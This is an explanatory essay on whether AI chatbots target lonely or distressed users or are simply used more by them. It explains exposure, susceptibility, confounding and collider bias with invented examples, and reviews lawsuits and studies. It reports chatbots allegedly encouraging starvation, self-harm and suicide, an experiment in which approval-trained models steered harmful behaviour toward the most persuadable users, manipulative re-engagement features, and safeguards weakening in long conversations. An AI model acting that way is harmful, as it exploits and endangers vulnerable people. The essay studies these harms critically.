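# Do chatbots target vulnerable users, or do vulnerable users use them more?

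## What a targeting claim says, and how heavy use can imitate it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer messages with text from a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of writing which words tend to follow others. Most people use them for practical work such as code, letters and homework. Others talk to them for company, and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer chatbots that play a friend, a partner or an invented character. The reported harms (dependence on the chatbot, deepening isolation, delusions and self-harm) fall heavily on users who are lonely, distressed or dependent.

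Two studies by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT are also the loneliest. MIT Media Lab's *ChatGPT may be making us lonelier*, which summarizes them, says that the chatbot may cause the loneliness or lonely people may seek it out. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites platform data in which about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, some 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania.

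Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that eight US states are suing OpenAI, partly over how ChatGPT responds to vulnerable people. In October 2026, Kentucky's attorney general released the full text of a complaint against Character.AI. NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* gives examples from it, including a chatbot that allegedly told a user unhappy with their appearance to stop eating for a week or two. The circumstances of those chats are unclear.

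At least four explanations fit this pattern, and all of them could be true at once. Chatbots may give vulnerable people worse replies than they give others. Vulnerable people may use chatbots more, and so see more of the bad replies that everyone gets. The same bad reply may hurt them more. And some of them may already have been ill and would have come to harm even if they had never used a chatbot.

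### What counts as targeting

Here, a *vulnerable user* is someone whose loneliness, distress, dependence or illness, measured before the period under study, raises their risk of harm. Loneliness measured afterwards could be a result of the chatbot use, and treating it as the reason for the harm would then be circular.

*Targeting* means that cues to users' vulnerability cause a chatbot to give them a higher proportion of harmful replies than it gives other users, when the request and the number of replies are the same. A cue could be an open statement ("I have nobody else to talk to"), a detail stored from an earlier conversation, or just the hour and tone of a message. Vulnerable users may give more of these cues. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, suggests that children and people with mental health difficulties may be more likely to form deep bonds with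 a chatbot and tell it sensitive things.

This definition doesn't require a motive. A language model that matches a user's despairing tone would meet it if this led to more harmful replies to despairing people, even though no engineer wanted that. *Optimised targeting* is the narrower and more worrying claim that training or product tuning produced the difference because it raised some rewarded measure, such as approval or time spent in the app. In a laboratory experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model on simulated approval, and it directed harmful behaviour at the simulated users who were easiest to win over. The experiment doesn't establish whether this has happened in a product.

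Whom a company advertises to is another separate question. In January 2025 the advocacy group TJLP (2025) and two partners asked the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate Luka, the maker of Replika. Their complaint alleges that Luka's advertisements target vulnerable people with promises of therapeutic benefit that no clinical study supports. It also alleges that the app's human-like design induces emotional dependence. Both allegations could be true even if the app responds to all its users in the same way. Advertising aimed at vulnerable people brings in more lonely users, so any harm the app causes will fall more often on lonely people.

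A chatbot can treat vulnerable users differently without treating them worse. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of how companion chatbots respond in sensitive conversations, found that Replika asked users at high psychological risk more follow-up questions when they described inner distress, and agreed with their stated beliefs less often. Most clinicians would probably call that an improvement. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, probed the same group less when they described troubles in their circumstances. It also gave users with a strong bond to their companion more warmth and less advice when they asked for help, which is hard to score because it could be kindness or a failure to help. Anyone who wants to show targeting therefore needs a standard of harm before counting, to decide which differences in replies are harmful.

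### Splitting the harm into its parts

For any group of users, the expected harm per person over some period can be written as a sum:

*expected harm per person = harm that would have occurred anyway + (exposure × harmful-reply rate × harm per harmful reply)*

Exposure is the number of chatbot replies a person receives. A group's harmful-reply rate is the share of the replies it receives that are harmful. Targeting would mean that vulnerable users have a higher harmful-reply rate than other users, while heavier use would mean that they have greater exposure.

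Prior illness counts as harm that would have occurred anyway. For example, ChatGPT has 490,000 weekly users in apparent crisis, but any population of several hundred million includes a great many people in crisis each week, with or without a chatbot. The figure shows how many people are at stake, but not whether ChatGPT's replies made any of them worse.

Exposure depends partly on *self-selection*, the process by which people's own traits and circumstances determine whether and how much they use a chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes studies suggesting that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use. The product may also drive heavier use, in which case use is a *mediator*, a step on the path from product to harm. *Dose* is how much a person uses a chatbot, in minutes, messages or days. Dose and exposure usually rise together, but half an hour of slow voice conversation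 exposes a person to a different number of replies than half an hour of rapid typing.

Targeting affects the harmful-reply rate, while *differential susceptibility* affects the harm per harmful reply, because the same words do more damage to one person than to another. Media researchers have long studied this idea, and *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies it to chatbots. It cites research on adolescents in which social media use went with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest. Time spent is therefore an incomplete measure of risk, and an average over all users can hide harm to some of them.

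Public health has an older version of this decomposition. The researcher Finn Diderichsen explained differences in illness between social groups partly through differential exposure and differential susceptibility. *School-related mediators in social inequalities in smoking*, which applies his framework to 20,399 adolescents, says differential exposure means that social groups can differ in how likely they are to encounter a hazard, and differential susceptibility means that the hazard's effect can depend on what else is acting on the person. *Who is worthy of protection?*, a later discussion of the model, describes health inequality as arising from the interplay of the two. *Conceptualizing the Mechanisms of Social Determinants of Health* argues that studying either alone gives an incomplete account of why groups differ.

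A calculation of harm from chatbots needs a separate term for the rate of harmful replies, which a calculation for cigarettes does not. A cigarette produces the same smoke whoever lights it, but a chatbot composes each reply in response to the person it is talking to. The rate of harmful replies can therefore differ between users, and evidence about exposure and susceptibility, however good, cannot settle whether targeting occurs.

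The formula makes two simplifications. It ignores good replies, which may prevent harm that would otherwise have occurred. It also treats every harmful reply as doing the same damage to a given person, when the tenth endorsement of a delusion may do more than the first. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue that episodes that look innocuous on their own can compound. If so, heavy users suffer more harm per harmful reply just because they use the chatbot more, which makes the effects of heavy use look even more like targeting.

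### A worked example

In this invented example, a chatbot has 1,000 users. A hundred of them are vulnerable and send 50 messages a day each, while the other 900 send 10 each. Every message gets one reply, and one reply in 1,000 is harmful, whoever receives it. To keep the sums simple, the example leaves out harm that would have occurred anyway.

The vulnerable users receive 5,000 replies a day and the others 9,000. At a rate of one harmful reply in 1,000 for both groups, vulnerable users get 5 a day and the others get 9. Vulnerable users are a tenth of the population but get 36% of the harmful replies. That is five times as many per person as the others get, although the chatbot treats both groups the same.

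Vulnerable users may also be more susceptible to harm. Suppose a harmful reply injures 20% of the vulnerable people who receive one and 4% of the others. The expected number of injuries per day is then 5 × 0.20 = 1 among vulnerable users and 9 × 0.04 = 0.36 among the rest, so vulnerable users suffer about 74% of the injuries. Each vulnerable user's risk is 25 times that of other users, because they are five times as exposed and five times as susceptible. None of the difference comes from targeting. A journalist collecting cases from this chatbot would still find that roughly three in four victims had been lonely or unwell beforehand, and might well conclude that it targets such people.

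A fivefold gap in use is also plausible. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. Participants' average daily use ranged from 1.01 to 27.65 minutes, with most people near the bottom of that range. The trial did not separate vulnerable users from others, so the range shows only how much individuals can differ.

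Suppose next that the invented chatbot does target vulnerable users, giving them a harmful reply in 2 of every 1,000 replies instead of 1, and treats the others as before. Vulnerable users now receive 10 harmful replies and suffer 2 injuries a day, which raises their share of all injuries from 74% to 85%. But an investigator who arrives later sees only the 85%, and other chatbots would produce the same figure. The table compares them. In every row the other 900 users are unchanged, with 9 harmful replies and 0.36 injuries a day.

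| Chatbot | Messages a day per vulnerable user | Harmful-reply rate for vulnerable users | Chance that a harmful reply injures them | Their injuries a day | Their share of all injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 1.0 | 74% |
| Targeting | 50 | 2 in 1,000 | 20% | 2.0 | 85% |
| Equal treatment, heavier use | 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 2.0 | 85% |
| Equal treatment, greater susceptibility | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 2.0 | 85% |
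| Targeting, lower susceptibility | 50 | 2 in 1,000 | 10% | 1.0 | 74% |
| Extra care toward vulnerable users | 50 | 1 in 2,000 | 20% | 0.5 | 58% |

The share of injured people who were vulnerable therefore can't show, on its own, whether a chatbot targets vulnerable users. That share can be higher under equal treatment (85%) than under targeting (74%). In the last row, the chatbot is twice as safe for vulnerable users as for anybody else, yet they still make up more than half of the injured.

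The number of harmful replies per person also fails to distinguish targeting from heavier use, since either can double it. The rate of harm per reply does distinguish them. It is 2 in 1,000 for vulnerable users against 1 in 1,000 for others in both targeting rows, equal in the equal-treatment rows, and reversed in the last row. One could in principle calculate the ratio of these rates from injuries, by dividing the ratio of injury risks by the ratios of exposure and susceptibility (for the first targeting row, 50 ÷ 5 ÷ 5 = 2). But the susceptibility figure is mostly guesswork, because it would be unethical to measure it by sending harmful replies to people at risk. Researchers can instead measure the rate directly by reading the replies and counting the harmful ones.

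Differences in how often rare events occur take more data to detect. On one day, the difference is between 5 harmful replies in 5,000 and 10 in 5,000, which chance alone could produce. Over 30 days, it is between 150 and 300, which chance would almost never produce if the replies are independent of one another.

### When a difference in rates is still not targeting

Suppose an investigator counts carefully and finds that vulnerable users get harmful replies at twice the rate of other users. This alone would not show targeting, because the definition also requires that the requests be equal.

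The same invented users can show the same doubling without targeting if the risk of a harmful reply depends on the subject. In this version, personal questions draw a harmful reply 3 times in 1,000 and other messages 0.5 times in 1,000, no matter who asks. Personal questions make up 60% of vulnerable users' messages and 20% of the others'. The overall rate for vulnerable users is then 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 in 1,000, and for the others it is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1 in 1,000. The gap disappears if we compare only personal questions.

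Real conversations differ by subject in this way. Sharma and colleagues rated conversations for their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgments with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to do so, compared with under 1% of those on software development. The rate also rose with signs of vulnerability in the user. Targeting would produce that pattern, but so would a difference in the subjects vulnerable users discuss, and the study's observational data can't distinguish between the two.

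Matching conversations by subject may not be enough. In the Kentucky complaint, one chatbot allegedly offered encouragement to a user who said they were considering cutting themselves. People who are not considering it do not send that message, so other users' logs contain no comparable reply. Because the request itself reveals the vulnerability, "the same request from a user who is not vulnerable" hardly has a meaning. The definition of targeting works best when the request does not itself reveal vulnerability, as when users ask about a medicine, a quarrel or a debt, and only some of them have mentioned being alone.

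Researchers often count conversations rather than replies, which can also mislead because a long conversation has more chances to go wrong. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful, about 0.5% of five-reply conversations contain at least one harmful reply, compared with about 4.9% of fifty-reply conversations. So if vulnerable users have longer conversations, their rate of harmful conversations could be nearly ten times higher even if their rate of harmful replies is the same. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) marked a conversation as containing an emotional cue if any message in it did, and they warn that this rule can similarly bias the count upward for long conversations.

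For the same reason, the invented figure of one in 1,000 is only loosely comparable with real ones. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a person's sense of reality in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300, and signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. These are rates per conversation, based on a language model's ratings of the transcripts, and they measure the potential for harm rather than the number of people who were actually harmed.

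### Confounding, reverse causation and randomisation

Most of what researchers know about heavy use comes from comparing people who chose to use chatbots a lot with people who chose not to. These comparisons can mislead for reasons unrelated to how the model behaves.

A *confounder* is a prior factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, creating a misleading association between them. For example, a bereavement might leave a person awake at night with nobody to talk to, so they talk to a chatbot, and also make them depressed. In a survey, heavy chatbot use and depression would then go together even if the chatbot had no effect on mood. Researchers can account for this by comparing bereaved people with other bereaved people, but only if they know who was bereaved. Phang and colleagues report this problem in their own platform data. A small set of users showed increasing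 emotional cues over three months, but the researchers lacked the information to tell whether the model or outside factors, such as life events, caused the increase.

*Reverse causation* means that the outcome produces the supposed cause. People may be lonely because they use chatbots, or use chatbots because they are lonely, and a single survey cannot distinguish the two. Following people over time helps, since it shows which change came first. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. On a broad measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use social chatbots more, and use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection. On a single question about emotional isolation, increased use predicted increased loneliness. Both directions may be real, though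 the analyses were exploratory and the two findings rest on different measures. Knowing which change came first also does not rule out confounding, because a third event, such as the bereavement, can come before both the chatbot use and the depression.

*Randomisation* deals with both problems by taking the choice away from the user. If a coin toss determines who gets which chatbot, the groups will on average be alike in bereavement, loneliness and everything else, including things nobody measured. A user's loneliness also cannot affect which chatbot they get. If the groups differ at the end by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from what the researcher assigned.

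Random assignment rules out self-selection only for the factors that were assigned. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to text or one of two voice styles, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversation. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot. The finding that those who spent longer with it ended up lonelier is therefore a comparison between people who chose differently, even though it comes from a randomised trial. In the revised abstract, the researchers report no significant effects from the assigned conditions. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show how participants would have fared without one.

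Even a trial that perfectly assigned minutes of chatbot use would measure only the effect of the amount of use. It could show that an hour a day makes lonely people lonelier without showing whether the chatbot answers them differently from other people. A test of targeting would instead randomise whether the user seems vulnerable. A researcher would send the same request many times, randomly choose which copies mention that the writer is alone or in despair, and compare the proportion of harmful replies between the two versions. Exposure and the request would then be the same for both. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) comes close to this design. Its simulated vulnerable users drew more concerning replies than simulated healthy users who approached the chatbots with the same six kinds of intent.

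## When heavy use is itself an effect of the product

In the worked example, 100 vulnerable users each sent 50 messages a day and the other 900 each sent 10. The product could have caused some of that use, which the example did not account for. Perhaps a lonely person would send only 20 messages a day if the app did not send reminders or make it awkward to leave. An analyst comparing the two groups has to decide whether to adjust for how much each group uses the app, and the right decision depends on what caused the use.

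### Three diagrams

Researchers often draw causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. Chatbot use can appear in at least three places in such a diagram.

Vulnerability may increase use regardless of the product, as when a bereaved person lies awake and talks to a chatbot. In that case, vulnerability leads to use, and use leads to harm. If bereavement also leads people to choose a companion app over a general assistant, a simple comparison of the two products will make the companion app look worse, because its users would have used any chatbot heavily. The habit of heavy use is a confounder here, and comparing people with equal habits removes that part of the distortion. But some kinds of vulnerability may not increase use. *The Rise of AI Companions* found no evidence that Character.AI users with smaller social networks used chatbots more intensively overall, and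 single users reported somewhat less intensive use than others.

Alternatively, features of the product may increase use, especially among vulnerable users. Use would then be a mediator, with the features causing harm by increasing use. There is some evidence that features increase use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes an audit in which manipulative farewell messages in companion apps significantly increased engagement. The audit used a general-population sample, so it remains unclear whether the effect is larger among vulnerable people.

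Researchers may also select participants by how much they use chatbots. Loneliness and a demanding job can both lead to heavy use, so a study of only heavy users selects people by a shared effect of the two. That can create a correlation between loneliness and demanding work that doesn't exist among users in general.

### What adjusting for use removes

Adjusting for use means comparing people who use the product the same amount, either by grouping them or with a statistical model. *Principles of confounder selection* gives the usual rule that an analyst estimating the total effect of something should not adjust for variables that may lie on the path from it to the outcome. Analysts therefore often don't adjust for anything that happened after the supposed cause began. By that rule, an analyst can adjust for how much people used chatbots before installing an app, but not for how much they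 used the app afterwards.

A survey that asks about use only once, months after people started, can't separate heavy use that the product caused from heavy use that users were already inclined toward. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* describes the same "confounder-mediator dilemma" in research on exercise, where obesity could be a cause or a result of exercising less. It reports a recommendation to publish results both with and without adjustment for such a variable. If the harm associated with a chatbot shrinks after adjustment for use, readers can then see how much the result depends on the adjustment, but not whether adjusting was right.

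Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, show that a wrong adjustment can exaggerate or reverse an effect as well as make it look smaller. In their simulation of education and breast cancer, the risk was 2 percentage points higher for women with more education. Adjusting for smoking increased the difference to 13 points. Education reduced smoking and smoking raised the risk, so the adjustment removed a benefit of education from the estimate and left in the ways education raised the risk.

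An analysis of a chatbot feature could err in the opposite direction. Suppose a memory feature makes the invented chatbot safer, because it recalls that a user is unwell, and the harmful-reply rate for vulnerable users falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. But suppose it also makes the chatbot more enjoyable to talk to, so each of these users sends 50 messages a day instead of 20. The hundred vulnerable users then receive a total of 2.5 harmful replies a day, up from 2 without the feature. An analyst who held use equal would report that the feature halved the number of harmful replies, when it raised the number by a quarter.

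Researchers can make this mistake even in a randomised experiment. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a school that randomly assigns students to a civics class to see whether it makes them more likely to vote. A researcher then compares only the students who have little interest in politics after the class. Those who took the class and are still uninterested are unusually hard to interest in politics, and often come from poorer families. The uninterested students who didn't take it include many who would have become interested if they had. The class can therefore appear to reduce voting even if it increases it. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres also reviewed 75 experimental articles in three leading political science journals and found that 46.7% adjusted for or selected on something the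 treatment might have affected.

Suppose a chatbot company switches on re-engagement features for a random half of its users, and a researcher compares only people who ended up sending more than 40 messages a day. Perhaps only the most distressed users send that many without the features, but the features lead some fairly contented people to do so too. The heavy users who had the features would then be in better health on average than those who did not, and the features would appear to protect people.

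Unmeasured causes add a further problem. If bereavement raises both use and depression, adjusting for use removes from the estimate the harm that comes from longer use, and also leaves the compared groups with different rates of bereavement. Smit and colleagues call this a double bias and note that its two parts may bias the estimate in opposite directions.

### Total effects and effects at fixed use

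None of this makes it wrong to hold use equal. It is the right thing to do when the question is how the model behaves per reply. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines the *controlled direct effect* as

*CDE(m) = E{Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)}*

Here Y is the outcome, 1 and 0 mean with and without the supposed cause, m is the level at which the researcher fixes the mediator, and E is the average over people. For a chatbot, Y could be the number of harmful replies a user receives and m the number of messages they send. The *total effect* is the difference the cause makes when use can also change.

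Suppose that without re-engagement features the invented vulnerable users would send 20 messages a day rather than 50, and the others 9 rather than 10. If one reply in 1,000 is harmful in every case, the features add, on average, 30 times as many harmful replies for each vulnerable user as for each of the others.

| | With the features | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies a day to the 100 vulnerable users | 5 | 2 |
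| Harmful replies a day to the 900 others | 9 | 8.1 |
| Injuries a day among vulnerable users | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Injuries a day among the others | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Vulnerable users' share of all injuries | 74% | 55% |

The total effect of removing the features is to prevent 3 of the 5 harmful replies that vulnerable users would have received each day. The controlled direct effect is zero at every level of use, because a person who sends 50 messages runs the same risk with or without the features. An analyst who adjusted for the number of messages would correctly conclude that the features don't make replies worse. But concluding from this that the features are harmless would overlook 0.6 injuries a day among vulnerable users.

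When a product both prolongs use and gives worse replies, there is no single way to divide the harm between the two. Suppose an update adds the features and also doubles the harmful-reply rate for vulnerable users to 2 in 1,000. Their harmful replies rise from 2 a day to 10, a total effect of 8. The direct effect of the worse replies is 2 if use is held at 20 messages and 5 if it is held at 50. Subtracting the direct effect from the total leaves either 6 or 3 as the part due to longer use. *Causal mediation analysis with double machine learning* (2020) states that this remainder is an indirect effect only if the cause and the mediator do not interact.

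The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed another pair of definitions, in which the amount of use is whatever it would naturally have been. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019) explains that the *natural direct effect* changes the cause but keeps the mediator at its old value, and the *natural indirect effect* does the reverse. Here the worse replies alone, at the old 20 messages, add 2 harmful replies a day, and the longer use alone, at the old rate, adds 3. The other 3 occur only because people send extra messages to a chatbot that has also become worse. For a regulator considering a daily limit of 20 messages, the controlled effect at 20 is more useful because it measures the extra harm that would remain under the limit.

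Comparing vulnerable users with others is also difficult because researchers cannot randomly assign loneliness. VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, faced a similar problem in research on racial inequality. They split an inequality into the part that would disappear if adult socioeconomic status were equal across groups and the part that would remain. The same split can be applied to the invented chatbot with its features on. If both groups used it equally, the gap in harmful replies per person would disappear, and the gap in injury risk would fall from 25 times to 5 times. The remaining gap would be differential susceptibility.

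Claims about targeting therefore need different estimates, depending on what they allege:

| Claim | What the comparison changes | Treatment of use | Estimate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot gives worse replies to people who seem vulnerable (targeting) | Cues to vulnerability | Equal | Direct effect on the harmful-reply rate |
| Training for approval or engagement made it do so (optimised targeting) | The training | Equal | Direct effect on the gap in rates between vulnerable users and others |
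| A feature keeps vulnerable users talking longer | The feature | The outcome itself | Effect on messages or minutes, by group |
| A product does more harm to vulnerable users than to others | The product | Free to change | Total effect on harm, by group |

A finding about one row doesn't settle the others. For example, a company that shows equal harmful-reply rates has answered the allegation in the first row but not the one in the last.

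### Can a uniform feature target anyone?

The re-engagement features in the example are the same for every user, but they add 30 messages a day for each vulnerable user and one for each non-vulnerable user. Vulnerable users are also five times as susceptible, so the features add 150 times as much injury risk for a vulnerable user as for a non-vulnerable one. People disagree about whether to call this targeting.

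The case for calling this targeting starts with why the features exist. They add 3,900 messages a day, of which vulnerable users send 3,000. If the company tests features and keeps those that raise the number of messages, it is keeping these mainly because of how vulnerable users respond. The software doesn't need to detect who is lonely, because the test has already selected whatever works on the people who find it hardest to leave. A company that has seen these results can't plausibly call the outcome an accident. A definition of targeting that covers only replies would also be easy to evade, since a company could stop its model from treating lonely users worse and get the same extra use from them with a feature that everybody receives.

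Targeting ordinarily means singling someone out, though, and a uniform feature treats everyone the same. A bar that stays open until four in the morning does more harm to alcoholics than to others, but it doesn't serve them different drinks. Almost anything that makes a chatbot pleasant to talk to, including patience and availability at night, will probably keep lonely people talking longer than others. If unequal effects were enough, a chatbot would be targeting lonely people just by being pleasant to talk to. Using the same word for a harmful uniform feature and for a model that responds badly to signs of despair would also hide that they need different remedies. A developer can correct the model by changing how it responds to those signs, but the uniform feature has to be removed or limited for everyone.

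The second argument is better for choosing a definition, so the definition used here excludes uniform features. The first argument is stronger on blame, because whether a company exploited vulnerable users through a uniform feature depends largely on whether it would have kept the feature if they had responded like everyone else. In the example, the features raise total messages by 39%, from 10,100 a day to 14,000. The rise would have been about 10% if vulnerable users had added only one message each, as the others did. If the company keeps only features that raise use by at least 20%, it kept these because of how vulnerable users responded. A researcher could determine this from the company's internal test results and launch rules, but not by comparing replies.

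Some features formally apply to all users equally but may affect vulnerable users more. For example, a rule that sends a message to anyone who has been talking for two hours after midnight responds to behaviour that may itself be a sign of vulnerability. A guilt-inducing farewell message is also a reply, so if the standard of harm counts it as harmful, it belongs in the harmful-reply rate as well as among the causes of longer use.

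### Samples that contain only heavy users

A *collider* is a variable that two others both influence. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one lands heads. The coins are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees a tail knows that the other coin shows a head. Studying only the tosses that ring the bell therefore creates a negative relationship between the coins.

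Heavy use can work like the bell. Take a new invented population of 1,000 users, of whom 200 are lonely and 300 use the chatbot mainly for work. The two are unrelated, so 30% of lonely users and 30% of the others are work users. Either trait makes heavy use much more likely:

| Group | Users | Chance of heavy use | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely, mainly work | 60 | 60% | 36 |
| Lonely, mainly other reasons | 140 | 50% | 70 |
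| Not lonely, mainly work | 240 | 50% | 120 |
| Not lonely, mainly other reasons | 560 | 5% | 28 |

Among heavy users, 34% of the lonely ones are work users, compared with 81% of the rest. Someone who is not lonely usually needs another reason to use chatbots heavily, and in this population that reason is work.

The relationship need not be negative. Its direction depends on how the two causes combine, as Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*. If loneliness made heavy use four times as likely, work made it twice as likely, and both together made it eight times as likely, the two would remain unrelated among heavy users. The relationship is negative when both together raise the chance by less than multiplying their separate effects would predict, as in the table.

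For yes-or-no traits like these, the size of the distortion follows from the four chances of heavy use. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, give the result in terms of the odds ratio, which is 1 when two traits are unrelated. Selection multiplies it by

*(chance with both traits × chance with neither) ÷ (chance with loneliness only × chance with work only)*

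In the example, this is (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.12. Among heavy users, the odds of being a work user are about an eighth as high for lonely people as for people who are not lonely.

Studying only heavy users can make chatbots appear to target lonely people when they don't. Suppose people who use a chatbot for work receive 1 harmful reply per 1,000, and people who use it for other reasons receive 2 because they ask more personal questions. Loneliness itself has no effect on the replies. Across all users, lonely people and others both receive 1.7 harmful replies per 1,000. Among heavy users, however, the rate is about 1.66 for lonely people and 1.19 for others. This 40% difference comes entirely from limiting the sample to heavy users, and comparing replies to similar requests would remove it.

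Research on other subjects has produced distortions of this kind. Griffith and colleagues describe a COVID-19 symptom app whose users were twice as likely to report an infection if they took ACE inhibitors, a blood pressure medicine. But among users who had taken a test, the medicine appeared mildly protective. Munafò and colleagues found that a genetic score for smoking was unrelated to mothers' education in a large British birth cohort, but the two were related in a sub-study of 1,018 mother-and-child pairs chosen because their DNA samples were available.

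A large sample doesn't correct this mistake and may make it look more convincing. In one of Munafò and colleagues' simulations, about 500,000 people joined a study from a population of 9 million, and the true relationship was zero. The bias was only −0.003 on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, but the confidence interval excluded zero in 55 of 100 runs. Platform records with millions of conversations could also produce precise but wrong estimates.

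The problem applies to any study that includes only heavy or regular users, such as the part of Phang and colleagues' work that sampled heavy ChatGPT users. It also affects surveys of why people talk to AI companions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 404 regular companion users in which fun and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing. If lonely people keep using an app whether or not they enjoy it, but other people keep using it only if they do, loneliness and enjoyment will be negatively related among regular users, whatever their relationship among everyone who tries the app.

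Researchers can correct for selection by weighting each person by one divided by their chance of entering the sample. In the example, each of the 28 heavy users with neither trait would count 20 times, which restores the original 560. But Gkatzionis and colleagues warn that the weights do not adequately remove the bias when those chances are estimated in the common way, with a logistic model that has no interaction between the traits. Calculating the weights also requires information about people who never became heavy users, which a study of heavy users alone does not collect.

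## Case reports, surveys and platform records of heavy users

Allegations that chatbots exploit vulnerable people appear most often in lawsuits. A complaint can quote months of one person's messages and so describe heavy use in more detail than a survey can. But testing whether a chatbot targets vulnerable people means comparing how it answers different users, and a complaint usually describes only one user.

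### Two complaints against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, his parents say that he began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was telling it about his anxiety and his feeling that life was meaningless. They say he used it for an average of 3.7 hours a day in March 2025 and eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day with it. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical help with suicide.

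The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, the model Adam was using. It remembered personal details, used empathetic language, agreed readily, encouraged users to keep talking and was available at any hour. They allege that OpenAI chose these features to make users dependent, and that its executives knew the features would endanger minors and other vulnerable people. They also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI dropped a rule requiring ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm, and instructed it to continue the conversation instead.

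Most of these claims are about GPT-4o's design and rules, which were the same for all users. The Raines come closer to alleging targeting when they say that the memory feature built up a psychiatric profile of Adam, which GPT-4o used to keep him engaged. If that's true, signs of his vulnerability shaped the replies he got. But we can't tell from the quoted replies what the chatbot would have written to a user without that profile.

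The Raines are suing for defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death. They can win without proving targeting, because a product can be defective even if it treats everyone alike. In *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), Kristie Carrier makes the same claims over the death of Alice Carrier. A verdict in either case might not settle whether ChatGPT treats vulnerable users differently.

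Some numbers in the Raine complaint may reflect how much Adam used ChatGPT more than how it behaved. According to his parents, he went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April, while messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold. If "a few dozen" means about 30, his total use also increased tenfold, and the proportion of such messages hardly changed. The Raines also say ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. But chatbot replies tend to be much longer than users' messages, and a reply urging someone to call a crisis line may mention suicide too.

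OpenAI's defence relies on Adam's earlier history. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company denies that ChatGPT caused his death. The company says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the family and their lawyer dispute the company's account and accuse it of releasing GPT-4o despite concerns about flattery and safety.

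Earlier suicidal thoughts would make Adam a vulnerable user and raise the chance that he would have come to harm anyway. They wouldn't show that ChatGPT's replies were safe, since a harmful reply may do the most damage to someone already at risk. The 100 referrals are hard to interpret without knowing how many messages called for one. By the Raines' count, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. If each referral answered a different flagged message, about a quarter of the flagged messages got a referral. Fortune (2025) reports the family's allegation that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not.

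Some people who sue describe no earlier vulnerability. In *Brooks v. OpenAI* (2025), Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old entrepreneur in Ontario, says he began using ChatGPT in 2023 for emails and other work, and found it useful for nearly two years before trouble began without warning. If he had no earlier illness, his case isn't an example of a chatbot targeting someone already vulnerable. Something must have changed, such as the model, how he used it or his circumstances.

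### When safeguards weaken in long conversations

The Raine complaint quotes an OpenAI statement from August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. It also cites two sets of tests of GPT-4o on requests for self-harm instructions, in which the model scored 100% on single prompts and 73.5% on longer dialogues. The dialogues may have been harder in other ways, so length may not explain the whole drop.

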